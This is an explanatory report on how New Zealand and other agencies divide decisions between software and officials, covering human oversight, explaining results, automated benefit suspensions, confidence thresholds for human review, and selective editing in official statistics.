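# AI in government decisions: human oversight, efficiency and explaining results

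## Background: operational algorithms, oversight and explanation

Government agencies use algorithms (step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out) to rank applications, flag risks, approve routine requests and sort written records into categories. The software is fast but makes mistakes, and human oversight is meant to ensure that somebody finds them and answers for them. Oversight includes any arrangement that lets people check, change or stop what an algorithm does, in a single case or across the whole system. It takes staff time, which agencies often buy the software to save.

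For the *Algorithm assessment report* (October 2018) from Stats NZ, New Zealand's statistics office, officials asked 14 agencies a standard set of questions about the algorithms they used. Most of the agencies expected to build systems that rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Stats NZ foresaw that agencies would find it hard to explain how such systems work and how a given outcome came about, and that they would have to keep weighing human oversight against efficiency. The efficiency gains could be large. For example, route-planning software at the Ministry of Education had cut the review of a school bus route from as much as four weeks to four hours.

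The pressure to save money has not eased since. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, said that the number of public servants, about 63,600 at the end of 2025, had to fall below 60,000 and that government needed to deploy AI to become more efficient, according to The Straits Times' *New Zealand to cut public service jobs, merge some departments in overhaul*. In early June the public servants' union, PSA (2026), welcomed AI as an aid to its members but attacked a law passed days before which, in the union's account, makes automated decisions on welfare benefits possible. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports from documents that the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, one of the 14 agencies, stopped drafting an AI policy in March, the same month it received a recommendation to expand AI "across all common processes".

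### What counts as an operational algorithm

The 2018 review sorted algorithms mainly by how their output affects people. An operational algorithm is an analytical process whose output makes, or materially informs, a decision with significant effects on people or groups. For example, Immigration New Zealand's visa triage software gives each application a risk rating, which guides the immigration officer on how much checking to do. Algorithms for policy and research find patterns or forecast demand and have no direct effect on anyone. Stats NZ's statisticians, for instance, combine 2,000 simulations of births, deaths and migration into population projections, so that the people who plan schools and hospitals know roughly how many users to expect. A business rule is a simple rule written by people that settles a case with little or no discretion, such as calculating weekly pay from hours worked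 and a pay rate.

The line between operational algorithms and business rules is not always clear. Visa triage runs on rules that people wrote, one of which rates an application as high risk if the applicant holds no acceptable travel document. It is an operational algorithm because of its consequences, whatever technique it uses. Business rules can also matter a great deal to the people they affect. The Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, described its process automation as business rules, although case managers can depart from them in, for example, a hardship application. Stats NZ asked agencies only for examples of their business rules, not a full list, so a simple formula that sets the size of someone's payment could have gone unrecorded.

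### Written rules, trained classifiers and language models

Suppose an agency asks people what job they do and needs to give each answer a code from a standard list of occupations. Statisticians call this task coding, or automatic coding when software does it. With written rules, a programmer enters "bricklayer" and its code, then has to add "brickie", "brick layer" and the misspellings, and do the same for every other occupation. *The Intelligent Coder* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2017) notes how much effort goes into writing complete descriptions of classifications at statistics offices.

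A trained classifier learns the link from examples instead. Developers give it many past answers with the correct codes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights until its codes mostly match the correct ones. In a simple design, each word has a weight for each occupation. The software adds up the weights for the words in a new answer and chooses the occupation with the highest total. The Australian bureau now offers other agencies a trained coder that maps "brickie" to occupation 371131, Bricklayer, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*.

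Training a classifier on answers that people have already coded saves a lot of rule-writing, but it makes the results harder to explain. An official can read a written rule and see why it applied, whereas nobody chose the classifier's weights for reasons an official could cite. The model will also probably reproduce any habitual mistakes made by the people who coded the answers.

Agencies use the same technique to forecast what people will do. The Ministry of Social Development has a machine-learning model that rates school leavers by their risk of long-term unemployment, using factors such as their truancy record and whether their parents received a benefit. Forecasts are harder to check than codes. A supervisor can check the code for a bricklayer's answer immediately, but the school leaver's outcome is not yet known, and the help that follows a high rating may change it.

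Classifiers usually give each result a confidence score, a number showing how likely the result is to be right. In an invented example, "brickie" might be coded as Bricklayer with a score of 0.97, while "manager", which fits dozens of codes, might get a best score of 0.30. An agency can then accept results with high scores and send the rest to staff. AIML4OS, a European project on machine learning for official statistics, uses a cut-off of this kind where software compares an answer with known phrases. It set the cut-off at 0.91 because that keeps errors below 3 to 4 per cent, about the rate for coding by hand. Because the scores are only estimates, an agency has to test them on cases with known answers before relying on them.

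A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and responds to written instructions in text. An agency does not have to retrain it for each task. An official can paste in part of a classification and ask for the best code, then ask the same model to summarise a case file or draft a letter. Agencies can therefore use AI for work other than sorting. In March 2026, Pennington also reported the business ministry's first trial of AI for drafting ministers' replies to the public.

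The drawback is that the agency did not choose most of the text an LLM learned from, and cannot inspect it. The Australian bureau was considering LLMs for its occupation coder, according to iTnews' *ABS "extensively" tests AWS-based occupation autocoder for June launch*. But the Australian Public Service Commission later described the service's core model as a hierarchical support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that suits lists in which broad groups divide into narrower ones. The Commission considers the model's relatively high explainability an advantage.

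### Who checks what

Visa triage has the most demanding form of oversight, in which a person decides each case. Immigration New Zealand was handling more than 800,000 applications a year in 2018, and an officer assessed and decided every one. This takes more work as the caseload grows, and the software still influences the decisions. The appendix to the 2018 report describes the risk level as having "no relationship with decision-making". That is hard to accept as it stands, because the rating determines how thoroughly the officer verifies an application, so a forged document is more likely to pass in an application rated low-risk.

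In passport renewals, a person handles only the exceptions. The Department of Internal Affairs runs more than 140 checks on an application, including automated facial recognition. Software approved about 40 per cent of renewals outright, and staff handled any application that contained errors or met a set risk threshold. The saving here is much larger, and the quality of oversight depends on the rule that picks out the exceptions. If the software wrongly approves a renewal and no check flags it, no official sees the case, and the applicant has little reason to complain.

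People can also audit the whole system by examining many results together or reviewing the rules and data behind them. Agencies sometimes give this job to a governance group, which monitors a model's performance, updates, and privacy and ethical standards. An audit can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a risk rule sending applicants from one country for extra checks far more often than their record warrants. However, it doesn't help an applicant who has already received a wrong decision unless somebody reopens the file. Agencies can combine these arrangements. At Immigration New Zealand, officers decided each visa, while a Triage Reference Group assessed changes to the risk rules and referred significant ones to a senior committee.

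Human oversight improves accuracy only where people do better than the software, and Stats NZ conceded that they may not. It cited research in which even simple checklists of risk factors predicted reoffending better than trained experts did. It argued for keeping people involved because the public is more familiar with decisions for which a particular person is accountable. An official who changes few results, or changes some for the worse, could provide that accountability and still be a poor safeguard against error.

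### What people ask to have explained

Someone affected by a decision may want to know how the system works in general, why it gave this result, or why the agency took this decision. The 2018 warning covered all three questions, which need different answers.

New Zealand's Department of Corrections calculates a risk score for offenders, which is the probability that a person will be reconvicted and imprisoned again within five years. A general account of the system can be short: the software uses around 30 variables, such as age, age at first offence, the number and seriousness of convictions and time spent in prison, and it does not use ethnicity. This account is the same for every offender, and the department can publish it once.

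A prisoner with a high score will want to know more than that. He may ask which entries in his record raised the score, whether they are correct, and what the score would have been without them. To answer, somebody has to trace one calculation, which is straightforward with a points table but may be very hard with a complex trained model. The Australian occupation coder is relatively easy to trace, because staff can identify the tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to a code. The Australian Public Service Commission also says the coder is explainable because it uses only the data the bureau trained it on, but this is a weaker reason, since a model trained on well-chosen data can still be opaque.

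If the department then places the prisoner in a higher security class, he can ask why. Even a perfect explanation of the score would not fully answer him, because staff consider the score together with the opinions of case managers, probation officers and psychologists. A proper answer has to cover the policy on security classes, the other evidence, and how much weight staff gave the score relative to that evidence.

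An agency may be able to meet one of these requests but not another. Stats NZ accepted that, for some algorithms in security or justice, describing how the output influenced the decision-makers may be better than publishing the details of the algorithm. The person affected would then learn much more about the decision than about the system.

### Statistics offices as users and as rule-setters

A national statistics office collects data from people, firms and other agencies and turns them into official figures on matters such as population, prices and employment. New Zealand's *Data and Statistics Act 2022* gives the Government Statistician, who is also chief executive of Stats NZ, sole responsibility for choosing the methods and classifications behind the office's statistics. The current Statistician, Colin Lynch, told the public broadcaster RNZ that the office produces more than 270 releases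 a year and hundreds of thousands of data series (*Collecting statistics*, 2026). Many such series rely on written answers that staff or software must code into categories, so statistics offices have long experience of choosing between the two.

New Zealand's statistics office, Stats NZ, also houses the Government Chief Data Steward, a post the government created in 2017, according to the *New Zealand data governance profile* by ESCAP, the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific. Stats NZ's chief executive holds the post, according to data.govt.nz's *Government Chief Data Steward (GCDS)*, so Lynch has held it since January 2026. The steward sets standards for how agencies collect and store data and can direct them to collect it, and agencies consult the steward on new data projects, according to the Public Service Commission's *System leads*. Stats NZ's area also includes algorithms.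 Its briefing for the Minister of Statistics (Stats NZ, 2024) lists automated decision-making among the matters on which the minister can influence and direct decisions.

The two roles overlapped in the 2018 review, which the Data Steward led with the Government Chief Digital Officer. Stats NZ was also one of the 14 agencies reviewed, all of which assessed their own algorithms. The Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments for agencies, followed in 2020. An office with both roles knows the work first-hand, but it also has an interest in rules it can easily meet.

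Much statistical coding affects published totals rather than individuals. If software classifies a bricklayer as a roofer, two national counts are off by one, but the bricklayer is unaffected. The law helps protect individuals by requiring the Statistician to take all reasonable steps not to disclose data in a form that could identify a person or organisation. The 2018 report lists no operational algorithms for Stats NZ. Coding errors do harm when they lean in one direction, because a skewed count can mislead everyone who uses it to plan services.

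Some coding can affect individual people or firms. By September 2025, six Australian government agencies were using the bureau's occupation coder, which can code answers on administrative forms as they arrive. A code assigned this way may be stored in a named applicant's file, where an official or other software can act on it. For firms, the New Zealand Parliament made an explicit exception to confidentiality that allows the Statistician to disclose non-sensitive details about a business, including its industry. A wrong industry code could therefore be disclosed outside the statistics office with the firm's name attached.

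## How agencies divide decisions between software and officials

The 2018 review covers many kinds of cases in which software and officials share a decision. In June and July that year, Stats NZ questioned agencies that collect tax, pay benefits, run prisons, guard the border and compensate accident victims. Each agency described its own algorithms, and Stats NZ summarised the answers.

Such answers show how agencies intend their systems to work, but not how often the software is wrong or whether busy staff follow the written procedure. James Maclaurin, a professor at the University of Otago, welcomed the review but said that a list is very different from an audit, according to Scoop's *Stock-take of AI in government a great start*. The choice of agencies also left gaps. The Ministry of Education reported that it used no algorithms to make decisions about individual pupils, but schools make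 those decisions, and Stats NZ did not question schools.

### Four ways of sharing a decision

The agencies' answers contain four main arrangements, which differ in how much the software settles before an official becomes involved.

| Arrangement and case | Input | Software's step | Official's step | Gain claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, with referral of the rest: passport renewals | The application, a new photograph, earlier passport data and the passport of the applicant's referee | Runs the checks and approves about 40% of renewals | Processes applications with errors or a high risk | Quicker service |
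| Triage: visas | The application and what the agency already knows about the applicant | Applies risk rules and gives a rating | Verifies as thoroughly as the rating requires, then decides | More consistent offices, faster processing, more attention to risky cases |
| Score for a professional: reconviction | About 30 variables, mostly from the criminal record | Calculates the probability of a return to prison within five years | Weighs the score with other professional opinions | Better predictions than judgement alone |
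| Automatic referral to an offer of help: school leavers | School history, family benefit record, reports to the child protection agency | Rates each school leaver and refers the top 40% | A service provider's staff make contact and offer support | Earlier help for people at risk of long-term unemployment |

Renewals suit automatic approval because the passport office already has a photograph and a record to compare with the new application. The Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers about 2 million injury claims a year, was also planning automatic approval, but without an existing record to compare with each new claim. In 2018 its staff reviewed every claim. The new system would use anonymised data from 12 million past claims to find the characteristics that made acceptance likely. It would then accept a simple claim immediately if the information showed that an accident had caused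 the injury, and send complex or sensitive claims to staff.

A system built this way automates past leniency but not past strictness. If staff used to accept too many claims for one type of injury, the software would automatically do the same. If they used to reject too many for another, the software would send those claims to staff, who could still accept them.

Immigration New Zealand claimed that visa triage improved consistency and speed but gave no figures. The Customs Service gave figures for a related system, which compares passengers and goods with profiles of known risks and passes the suspicious ones to an officer. After Customs refined its algorithms between 2014 and 2016, the volume of illegal drugs it seized in the mail rose by 245 per cent. It also inspected 45 per cent fewer legitimate consignments, although trade grew by 57 per cent. A rise in smuggling could account for some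 of the extra seizures, but it would not explain the drop in inspections of legitimate consignments.

The reconviction model measures how serious an offence is by the average sentence, in days, that courts impose for it, and it gives recent offences more weight. Staff use the model's score when they decide how closely to supervise someone on a community sentence, who can join a rehabilitation programme and which security class a prisoner belongs in. The score can also influence release on parole. The review does not report how accurate the model is or how often staff depart from its score.

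Police officers use two such scores when they attend a family violence incident. One comes from police records and estimates the chance that the perpetrator will commit a crime against a family member within two years. The other comes from questions officers work through at the scene, so it depends on how well they judge the situation.

The Ministry of Social Development's model for school leavers rates the top 10 per cent as high risk, the next 10 per cent as medium and the next 20 per cent as low. It refers all three groups to service providers, and the rating also determines how much funding a provider gets. More than 60,000 young people had accepted help since 2012, about a third of them after the algorithm referred them. According to Stats NZ, those with a high rating gained most and spent less time on a benefit than people who did not use the service. However, young people who accept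 help may be more motivated than those who turn it down, so some of that difference is probably not due to the service.

### Why agencies automate favourable decisions first

No agency described software making a significant decision against someone, such as reducing an entitlement or restricting their freedom, without human oversight. Most of the decisions that agencies automated were approvals or offers.

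Agencies have good practical reasons to automate approvals first. An applicant who receives a passport is unlikely to ask why, but one who is refused may well appeal, and then an official has to give reasons and defend them. Software can also approve a case by confirming that nothing is wrong with it, whereas a fair refusal may depend on circumstances that the form does not capture. Wrong refusals can also do more harm than wrong approvals. If the accident scheme accepts a bad claim, it loses a little money, but if it rejects a good one, an injured person may go without treatment or income.

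Approvals also come in very large numbers. The Winter Energy Payment helps more than 900,000 people with heating costs. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*, from February 2025, estimates that granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. Each would have to process nearly 40 grants a day, almost all of them routine.

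Stats NZ reported one existing exception and one likely to follow. Inland Revenue could automatically take money from a person's wages or bank account to cover debts such as child support. It first gave the person a chance to settle the debt on their own terms, and afterwards notified them and offered a review. A bill then before Parliament would let the courts' software order deductions for unpaid fines without a decision by a collections officer, if the person could ask for a review.

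Stats NZ was comfortable with both because legislation would clearly authorise the automation after public scrutiny. But a deduction from someone's wages is a significant decision against them. These deductions fit the review's main finding only if the chance to object counts as human oversight.

### How much is left for the official to decide

In most of the other cases, an official makes the final decision, but the software may already have determined which cases she sees, in what order, and how closely she looks at each one.

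The Ministry of Justice uses a points system to order the work of its collections officers, who deal with about 500,000 cases a year. Points depend on, among other things, the size and type of the penalty and whether the ministry has an address or employer for the debtor. Officers have discretion over what to do in each case. But if they have more work than they can finish, the cases with few points wait without an officer deciding that they should. The order matters less when everyone is dealt with soon enough. Stats NZ credited a similar tool, which ranks patients for non-urgent surgery, with helping hospitals treat all of them within four months.

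Visa triage affects how much officers find out about each application. Immigration New Zealand said its system helps staff spot new risks and see where old ones have disappeared. This is likely to work well only for applications rated high-risk. Officers will rarely find forgeries among applications they check lightly, so a low rating will seem correct even when it is wrong.

With school leavers, the software determines whom the service contacts. The model rates 60 per cent of them as very low risk and does not refer them, and no official considers their cases individually. This is less harsh than a refusal, since most people who accepted help came to the service by another route. But a young person who does not know about the service could miss out because of a rating nobody looked at. The Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard* now lists identifying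 young people for this service as an automated decision, which seems the right description.

An official has real control over a decision when she sees the case, has information the software lacks, and has time to act on it. Officials have the most control when they use the reconviction score, because psychologists and probation officers know things about an offender that are not in the criminal record. An officer told to check a low-risk visa application lightly has much less control. Even officials who can disagree with the software may not do so. John Zerilli, a philosopher at Otago, warned at the time that a "human in the loop" can give false reassurance if people come to depend on the algorithm.

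Maclaurin complained that the review also contained "almost no consideration of fairness" and did not discuss whether the pattern of the software's errors differed between groups. He asked whether an agency should use a tool that makes the average person better off but leaves a few unusual people much worse off.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model identifies 80 per cent of at-risk school leavers in cities but only 50 per cent in rural areas, where truancy records are incomplete. The service could reach more people than before and improve its average results, while half of the rural teenagers who needed help never got a call. An agency would discover this only if it measured errors separately for each group. Leaving a characteristic out of the model, as the Department of Corrections does with ethnicity, does not remove the need for this check, because other variables can carry much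 of the same information.

Stats NZ did discuss the general risk that biased data would reinforce inequality. It also found that only a minority of agencies had a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development, and that few regularly reviewed the algorithms they already used. Maclaurin's criticism still stands, because no one can tell from a warning about bias which of these systems were unfair.

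### What has changed in New Zealand since 2018

Government surveys show AI use growing quickly. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Full results* lists 108 uses of AI reported by 37 agencies in 2024, mostly to make internal work more efficient. A year later, the Government Chief Digital Officer's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* listed 272 uses from 70 organisations. Of these, 55 were in operation, up from 15, and only a small percentage dealt directly with the public. In 2026, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* listed 545 uses, with 167 in operation, although only 59 organisations took part. The average therefore rose from about four uses per organisation to nine in a year. More than half of the uses now support public-facing services at least indirectly.

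It is hard to tell from these totals who makes decisions, because each system counts as one use, whether it summarises meetings or sorts thousands of applications. The surveys are also about AI, whereas the most important recent change in automated decisions mainly involves written rules.

In New Zealand's welfare system, the Social Security Act has allowed the Ministry of Social Development to use software to count child support as income since July 2023, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023). Extra income can reduce a benefit, so this can leave a parent worse off. The ministry estimated that without the software it would have needed about 150 more full-time staff. In 2025 the government proposed reviewing certain benefits at least once a year, partly with software, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Mandatory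 Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025). The bill became law.

A much broader law followed in 2026. The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* lets the ministry approve an automated system "to make any decision" under specified provisions, with safeguards. Parliament passed it under urgency at the end of May, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), so it skipped the select committee stage, at which the public can comment (Crimp, *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*). The Human Rights Commission warned that this removed a critical step for testing the safeguards, according to CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026).

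Since 1 July, the ministry has used software under the new rules to review two benefits for people who care for children, the Orphan's Benefit and the Unsupported Child's Benefit. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) sets out the steps. The software first identifies carers exempt from the review. If a carer confirms online that nothing has changed, the software continues the benefit and sets the next review date. If a carer does not respond by the deadline, the software suspends the benefit.

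The law requires staff to review some cases before payments continue. For example, if someone has declared no change in income or in housing or disability costs for three years, staff must consider whether they need more information. This check protects the ministry from overpaying. When a carer misses the deadline, software can stop the payments without a similar check. This partly reverses the arrangement agencies generally used in 2018, when software approved cases and staff handled those that might be refused.

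A caregiver's benefit can include a child who has turned 18 but is still in education and financially dependent. If the caregiver did not answer a letter from the Ministry of Social Development, software used to keep the child in the benefit until the end of the year. Under another part of the law, it has removed the child instead since 4 September. The ministry expects this to save about $20.5 million over five years, according to its disclosure statement to Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). Some of that money would have gone to families who no longer qualified, but some families who still qualify will probably also lose money because they missed or did not understand the letter.

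Automatic suspensions began before this law. The ministry acknowledged in February 2025 that it was already suspending and cancelling some benefits automatically, including the two for carers, when people did not complete a review. It was relying on discretionary powers and told its minister that it needed "clear legislative authority" to reduce its legal risk, according to the Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025). Stats NZ had accepted automated deductions in 2018 because the law already provided for them or soon would.

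In Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* (2026), the ministry defends its approach by saying that it automates only decisions with clear criteria and no discretion, does not use generative AI for them, and will have a person review any decision a client challenges. Its standard also lets reviewers correct a decision and look beyond the facts the software used. These safeguards are useful, but the standard covers machine learning as well as fixed rules, so future systems could be harder to follow. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about such a general power to automate decisions.

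The 2018 finding no longer describes New Zealand's government. Software now suspends benefits that people may still be entitled to, and an official doesn't have to look at the case first. A later review by a person helps only those who ask for one, and a carer who missed the first letter may also miss the letter about the suspension.

A repeat of the 2018 review might not record a rule that suspends a benefit after a missed deadline, because it could easily count as a business rule. Agencies also have some freedom to judge which decisions are significant. In its disclosure statement, the ministry had to answer whether the 2026 bill created or amended a decision-making power that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. It answered no, although it had acknowledged earlier in the same document that suspensions could cost people income.

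## Deciding which cases a person should check

If an agency accepts results with high confidence scores and sends the rest to staff, it has to choose a cut-off score, known as the referral threshold. A low threshold saves staff time but lets more errors through, while a high one sends officials many cases that the software got right. The best level depends on what a review costs, how much harm a mistake does and how often the reviewers make mistakes themselves.

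### Working out the threshold

A well-calibrated confidence score should give the probability p that the software's result is right. Suppose reviewing a case costs r, a wrong result costs e, and reviewers get a share h of their cases wrong.

If the agency accepts the result, there is a 1 − p chance of an error, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × e. If an official reviews the case, the agency pays r and there is still a chance h of an error, so the expected cost is r + h × e. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × e is less than r + h × e. Dividing both sides by e and rearranging gives the rule. Accept the automatic result when:

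p > 1 − h − r/e

In this invented example, an agency has 100,000 records to code. A review costs $0.60, an error costs $5, and reviewers get 4 per cent of cases wrong. The threshold is 1 − 0.04 − 0.12, or 0.84, where 0.12 is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The software is right on 95 per cent of the records that score above the threshold, which make up 70 per cent of the total. It would be right on only 60 per cent of the rest, so staff review them.

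| Policy (invented figures) | Reviews | Errors left | Cost of reviews | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff review everything | 100,000 | 4,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Software decides everything | 0 | 15,500 | $0 | $77,500 | $77,500 |
| Threshold of 0.84 | 30,000 | 4,700 | $18,000 | $23,500 | $41,500 |

Using the threshold costs about half as much as either alternative. It leaves 700 more errors than full manual review, but avoiding them would take another 70,000 reviews and cost $60 per error.

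If an error costs $50 instead of $5, the threshold rises to 0.948. With these reviewers it can't go above 0.96, however serious the errors are, because beyond that point the software is more likely to be right than they are. An agency close to that limit would gain little by sending its reviewers more cases, and would do better to make them more accurate.

The 4 per cent figure is close to the error rate that AIML4OS gave for coding by hand. But the cases that reach reviewers are usually harder than average, so an agency should measure h on those cases. If reviewers got 15 per cent of them wrong, the threshold would fall to 0.73.

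### When confidence scores are wrong

The rule depends on the scores being calibrated. Suppose that results scored 0.9 are right only eight times in ten. At the original prices, accepting one costs $1.00 on average, while reviewing it costs $0.80, including the cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The software still accepts it because 0.9 is above the 0.84 threshold.

An agency can test whether the software's confidence scores match its accuracy by having staff code a random sample of results from each band of scores without seeing the software's answers. If results scored around 0.9 are right 80 per cent of the time, the agency can treat 0.9 as 0.8. This correction works only if wrong results tend to score lower than right ones.

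A model's probability scores sometimes fail to show which answers a person should check. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a set of LLMs that sort replies to public consultations by theme. The probabilities behind the yes-or-no answers were close to 1 for every answer the department's analysts tested, including those that human reviewers rejected. The analysts had expected lower probabilities for wrong answers. They concluded that the probabilities measured how likely the model was to produce the word "True" after a given prompt, not whether the theme was present. No threshold can separate good answers from bad ones if they all have the same score. The analysts suggested that disagreement between the LLMs might be a better sign that a reply needs an expert, but they had not yet built a check based on it.

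Scores that are accurate in testing can also be wrong in use. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) cites a model that scored 97.4 per cent on products with known codes. On new data from discount stores, it correctly coded only 41.4 per cent of expenditure. The two figures are not directly comparable because the second is a share of expenditure, but an agency that had set its threshold using the test data would probably have accepted many wrong codes.

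Confidence scores that match a tool's accuracy on ordinary cases could also be too high for difficult ones. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool at Statistics Spain that assigns businesses one of 664 codes from a short description of what they do. In testing, its first choice was right 69 per cent of the time. This fell to 53 per cent on a harder set of descriptions, from people who had written to the office to ask for the right code.

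The Spanish tool also adds up the scores of the classes within each broader group, which could save some reviews. In a hypothetical case, two kinds of bakery might score 0.50 and 0.40. Neither reaches the 0.84 threshold, but their group scores 0.90. An office that needs only the group could accept that result without a person checking the kind of bakery.

### Unequal costs, unequal errors and full queues

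The simple rule uses one cost for all errors, but a wrongful refusal often does more harm than a wrongful approval. Suppose that a wrongful approval costs $5 and a wrongful refusal $50, with the same reviewers as before. The calculation must also account for reviewers making either kind of mistake. The agency should accept the software's approvals when its confidence is above about 0.62, but accept its refusals only when its confidence is above about 0.98. The threshold for approvals is low because sending a good application to a reviewer creates a small risk that the reviewer will refuse it.

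This supports the practice New Zealand's agencies described in 2018, when software mostly made approvals and offers. The newer software that suspends a carer's benefit after a missed deadline is harder to justify this way. It follows a fixed rule and has no confidence score, but the same arithmetic applies. On these invented costs, reviewing each case before suspension would be worthwhile if more than about 2 per cent of the carers who missed the deadline were still entitled to the benefit.

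An agency pays for a wrongful approval out of its own budget, but the family that loses a payment bears most of the cost of a wrongful refusal. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore set the threshold for refusals too low.

A threshold can also work well on average and badly for one group. For example, 10,000 results might have a score of 0.90, with 9,000 from fluent writers and 1,000 from people still learning the language. If the software is right on 92 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent, and a calibration test on the combined results would not detect the problem. The learners' accuracy is well below the threshold of 0.84, so a person should check their cases, but their score of 0.90 would let them through unchecked, 280 of them with errors.

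The Department for Transport looked for differences of this kind in 3,612 answers to three questions, from people who had stated their age, ethnicity, education, disability, gender and main language. It found no evidence that its tool was systematically less accurate for any group. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reported that the tool was less accurate for some groups. However, all the participants came from an online research panel, only seven had no formal qualifications and only 11 were 70 or older. The panel probably included few people who struggle with written English or with computers.

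The threshold may refer more cases than staff can check. If it refers 30,000 cases and staff have time for 20,000, the agency can lower it until only 20,000 are referred. This works if all errors are equally serious, because staff still check the most doubtful cases.

If some errors cost more than others, the agency should rank cases by the expected saving from a review, which is (1 − p − h) × e before subtracting the cost of the review. With h still at 4 per cent, reviewing a case with a confidence (p) of 0.60 and an error cost (e) of $5 saves an expected $1.80. Reviewing a case with a confidence of 0.90 and an error cost of $50 saves an expected $3.00, so staff should review it first even though the software is much more likely to have got it right.

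### Selective editing

Statistics offices have ranked records in a similar way for decades. They call finding and correcting errors in their data "editing". According to de Waal's *Selective Editing* (2013), staff did this entirely by hand for many years, record by record. Barragán and colleagues cite an estimate that editing can still take up to 20 per cent of the resources used to produce statistics.

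With selective editing, staff check the records whose errors could change a published total the most. The score for each record is:

score = survey weight × probability of an error × likely size of the error

The weight is the number of people or firms that one member of the sample represents. In the standard version described in *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022), the size of the error is the difference between the reported value and a value predicted from, for example, the firm's earlier returns. Here are three invented records from a survey of annual turnover.

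| Record | Reported | Predicted | Probability of an error | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner shop | $500,000 | $300,000 | 30% | 200 | 12,000,000 |
| Supermarket chain | $90,000,000 | $80,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| Hairdresser | $101,000 | $100,000 | 95% | 200 | 190,000 |

Staff should check the corner shop first because it represents 200 others, even though the gap in the supermarket's figures is 50 times as large. The hairdresser's return is almost certainly wrong, but correcting it would hardly change the total.

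Burakauskaite and Nekrasaite Liege divide each score by the estimated total to make it easier to interpret. If total turnover were $2 billion, the corner shop's score would be 0.6 per cent of it. A record with several doubtful figures gets one overall score, either the largest of its separate scores or their sum, and staff check records from the highest score down to a cut-off. *Selective Editing in Python*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, documents a ready-made tool that calculates such scores and marks the records for staff to edit.

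The probability of an error can be expressed as a yes-or-no flag or as a number on a continuous scale. The 2022 study compared the two and found that the continuous version picked out the important records more efficiently.

In selective editing, staff do not look at records with low scores, so the office doesn't know what errors remain in them or whether those errors lean in one direction. *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* proposes that staff also edit a random sample, which would let the office estimate the remaining bias and correct for it. An agency that accepts results above a confidence threshold also needs random checks, because its reviewers otherwise see only the cases below it.

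The method is designed for totals and would be a poor way to treat individuals. A benefits office can't ignore a payment that is almost certainly wrong just because the amount is small compared with national spending. But it can still use the formula if it replaces the effect on the total with the harm to the person.

### Statistics Spain's machine-learning scores

The difficult part of the formula is estimating how likely a record is to be wrong. Statistics Spain keeps past survey answers both as people gave them and as staff corrected them, so Barragán and colleagues could train a model to recognise the records that had needed correction. They used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees.

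The method was tested on Spain's part of the European health survey, for a variable that assigns people to a social class by occupation. An answer like this is either right or wrong, so a record's ranking score is its survey weight multiplied by the probability of an error. The model estimates that probability from details such as age, education, economic activity and job situation. Staff first reviewed 5,000 records without any selection. The top half of the ranked list contained about 75 per cent of the records with errors, and the survey's experts used this result to set the cut-off.

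Checking half the records in random order would have found about half the errors, so the ranking made each review about one and a half times as productive. This is a useful gain, but a quarter of the errors were in the half that staff would skip. Staff finished the editing later, when they looked at aggregate figures. An agency that decides individual cases cannot catch the remaining errors this way, because an error in one person's file will not be visible in a total.

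Each record that staff review joins the training data before the next batch arrives, which keeps the model up to date. But once the cut-off is in place, most new examples come from records that already looked suspicious. This may limit what the model can learn, and a new kind of error among the low scores could go unnoticed for a long time. Random checks of low-scoring records would help here too.

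Choosing which amounts of money to check requires two models, one to predict the probability of an error and another, trained only on incorrect records, to predict its size. Statistics Spain tested this on turnover figures from more than 24,000 complete records in a survey of service businesses, as reported in Bohnensteffen's master's thesis, *Selective Data Editing of Continuous Variables with Random Forests in Official Statistics*. The team found that staff could close the gap between the estimated total and the total after full editing more efficiently by starting with the records that had the highest scores. The team needed a separate model for firms that had left the turnover question blank, because there was no reported value to compare with a prediction.

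The approach is spreading to other kinds of data. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, used machine learning to rank records from a survey of household finances, in which people may forget or misreport assets, income and debts. Any office that wants to do the same needs to have kept its uncorrected data, but many systems overwrite wrong values with the right ones, which destroys the examples a model would learn from.

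### Combining the answers of several reviewers

Training a model and testing its calibration both require correct answers, which usually come from people. People make mistakes, so an agency may ask several of them about the same case. It then has to decide how much each opinion should count.

Beskorovainyi examined this problem for consumer price statistics, where product names from shop receipts must be sorted into categories. The names are short and messy, and "coconut milk" should not count as milk. In the system he studied, reviewers cast weighted votes on whether a product belongs in a category. Each reviewer's weight starts at 1, rises by 0.1 (to a maximum of 2) when they agree with the weighted majority, and falls by 0.1 (to a minimum of 0) when they disagree. Tied cases go to another person.

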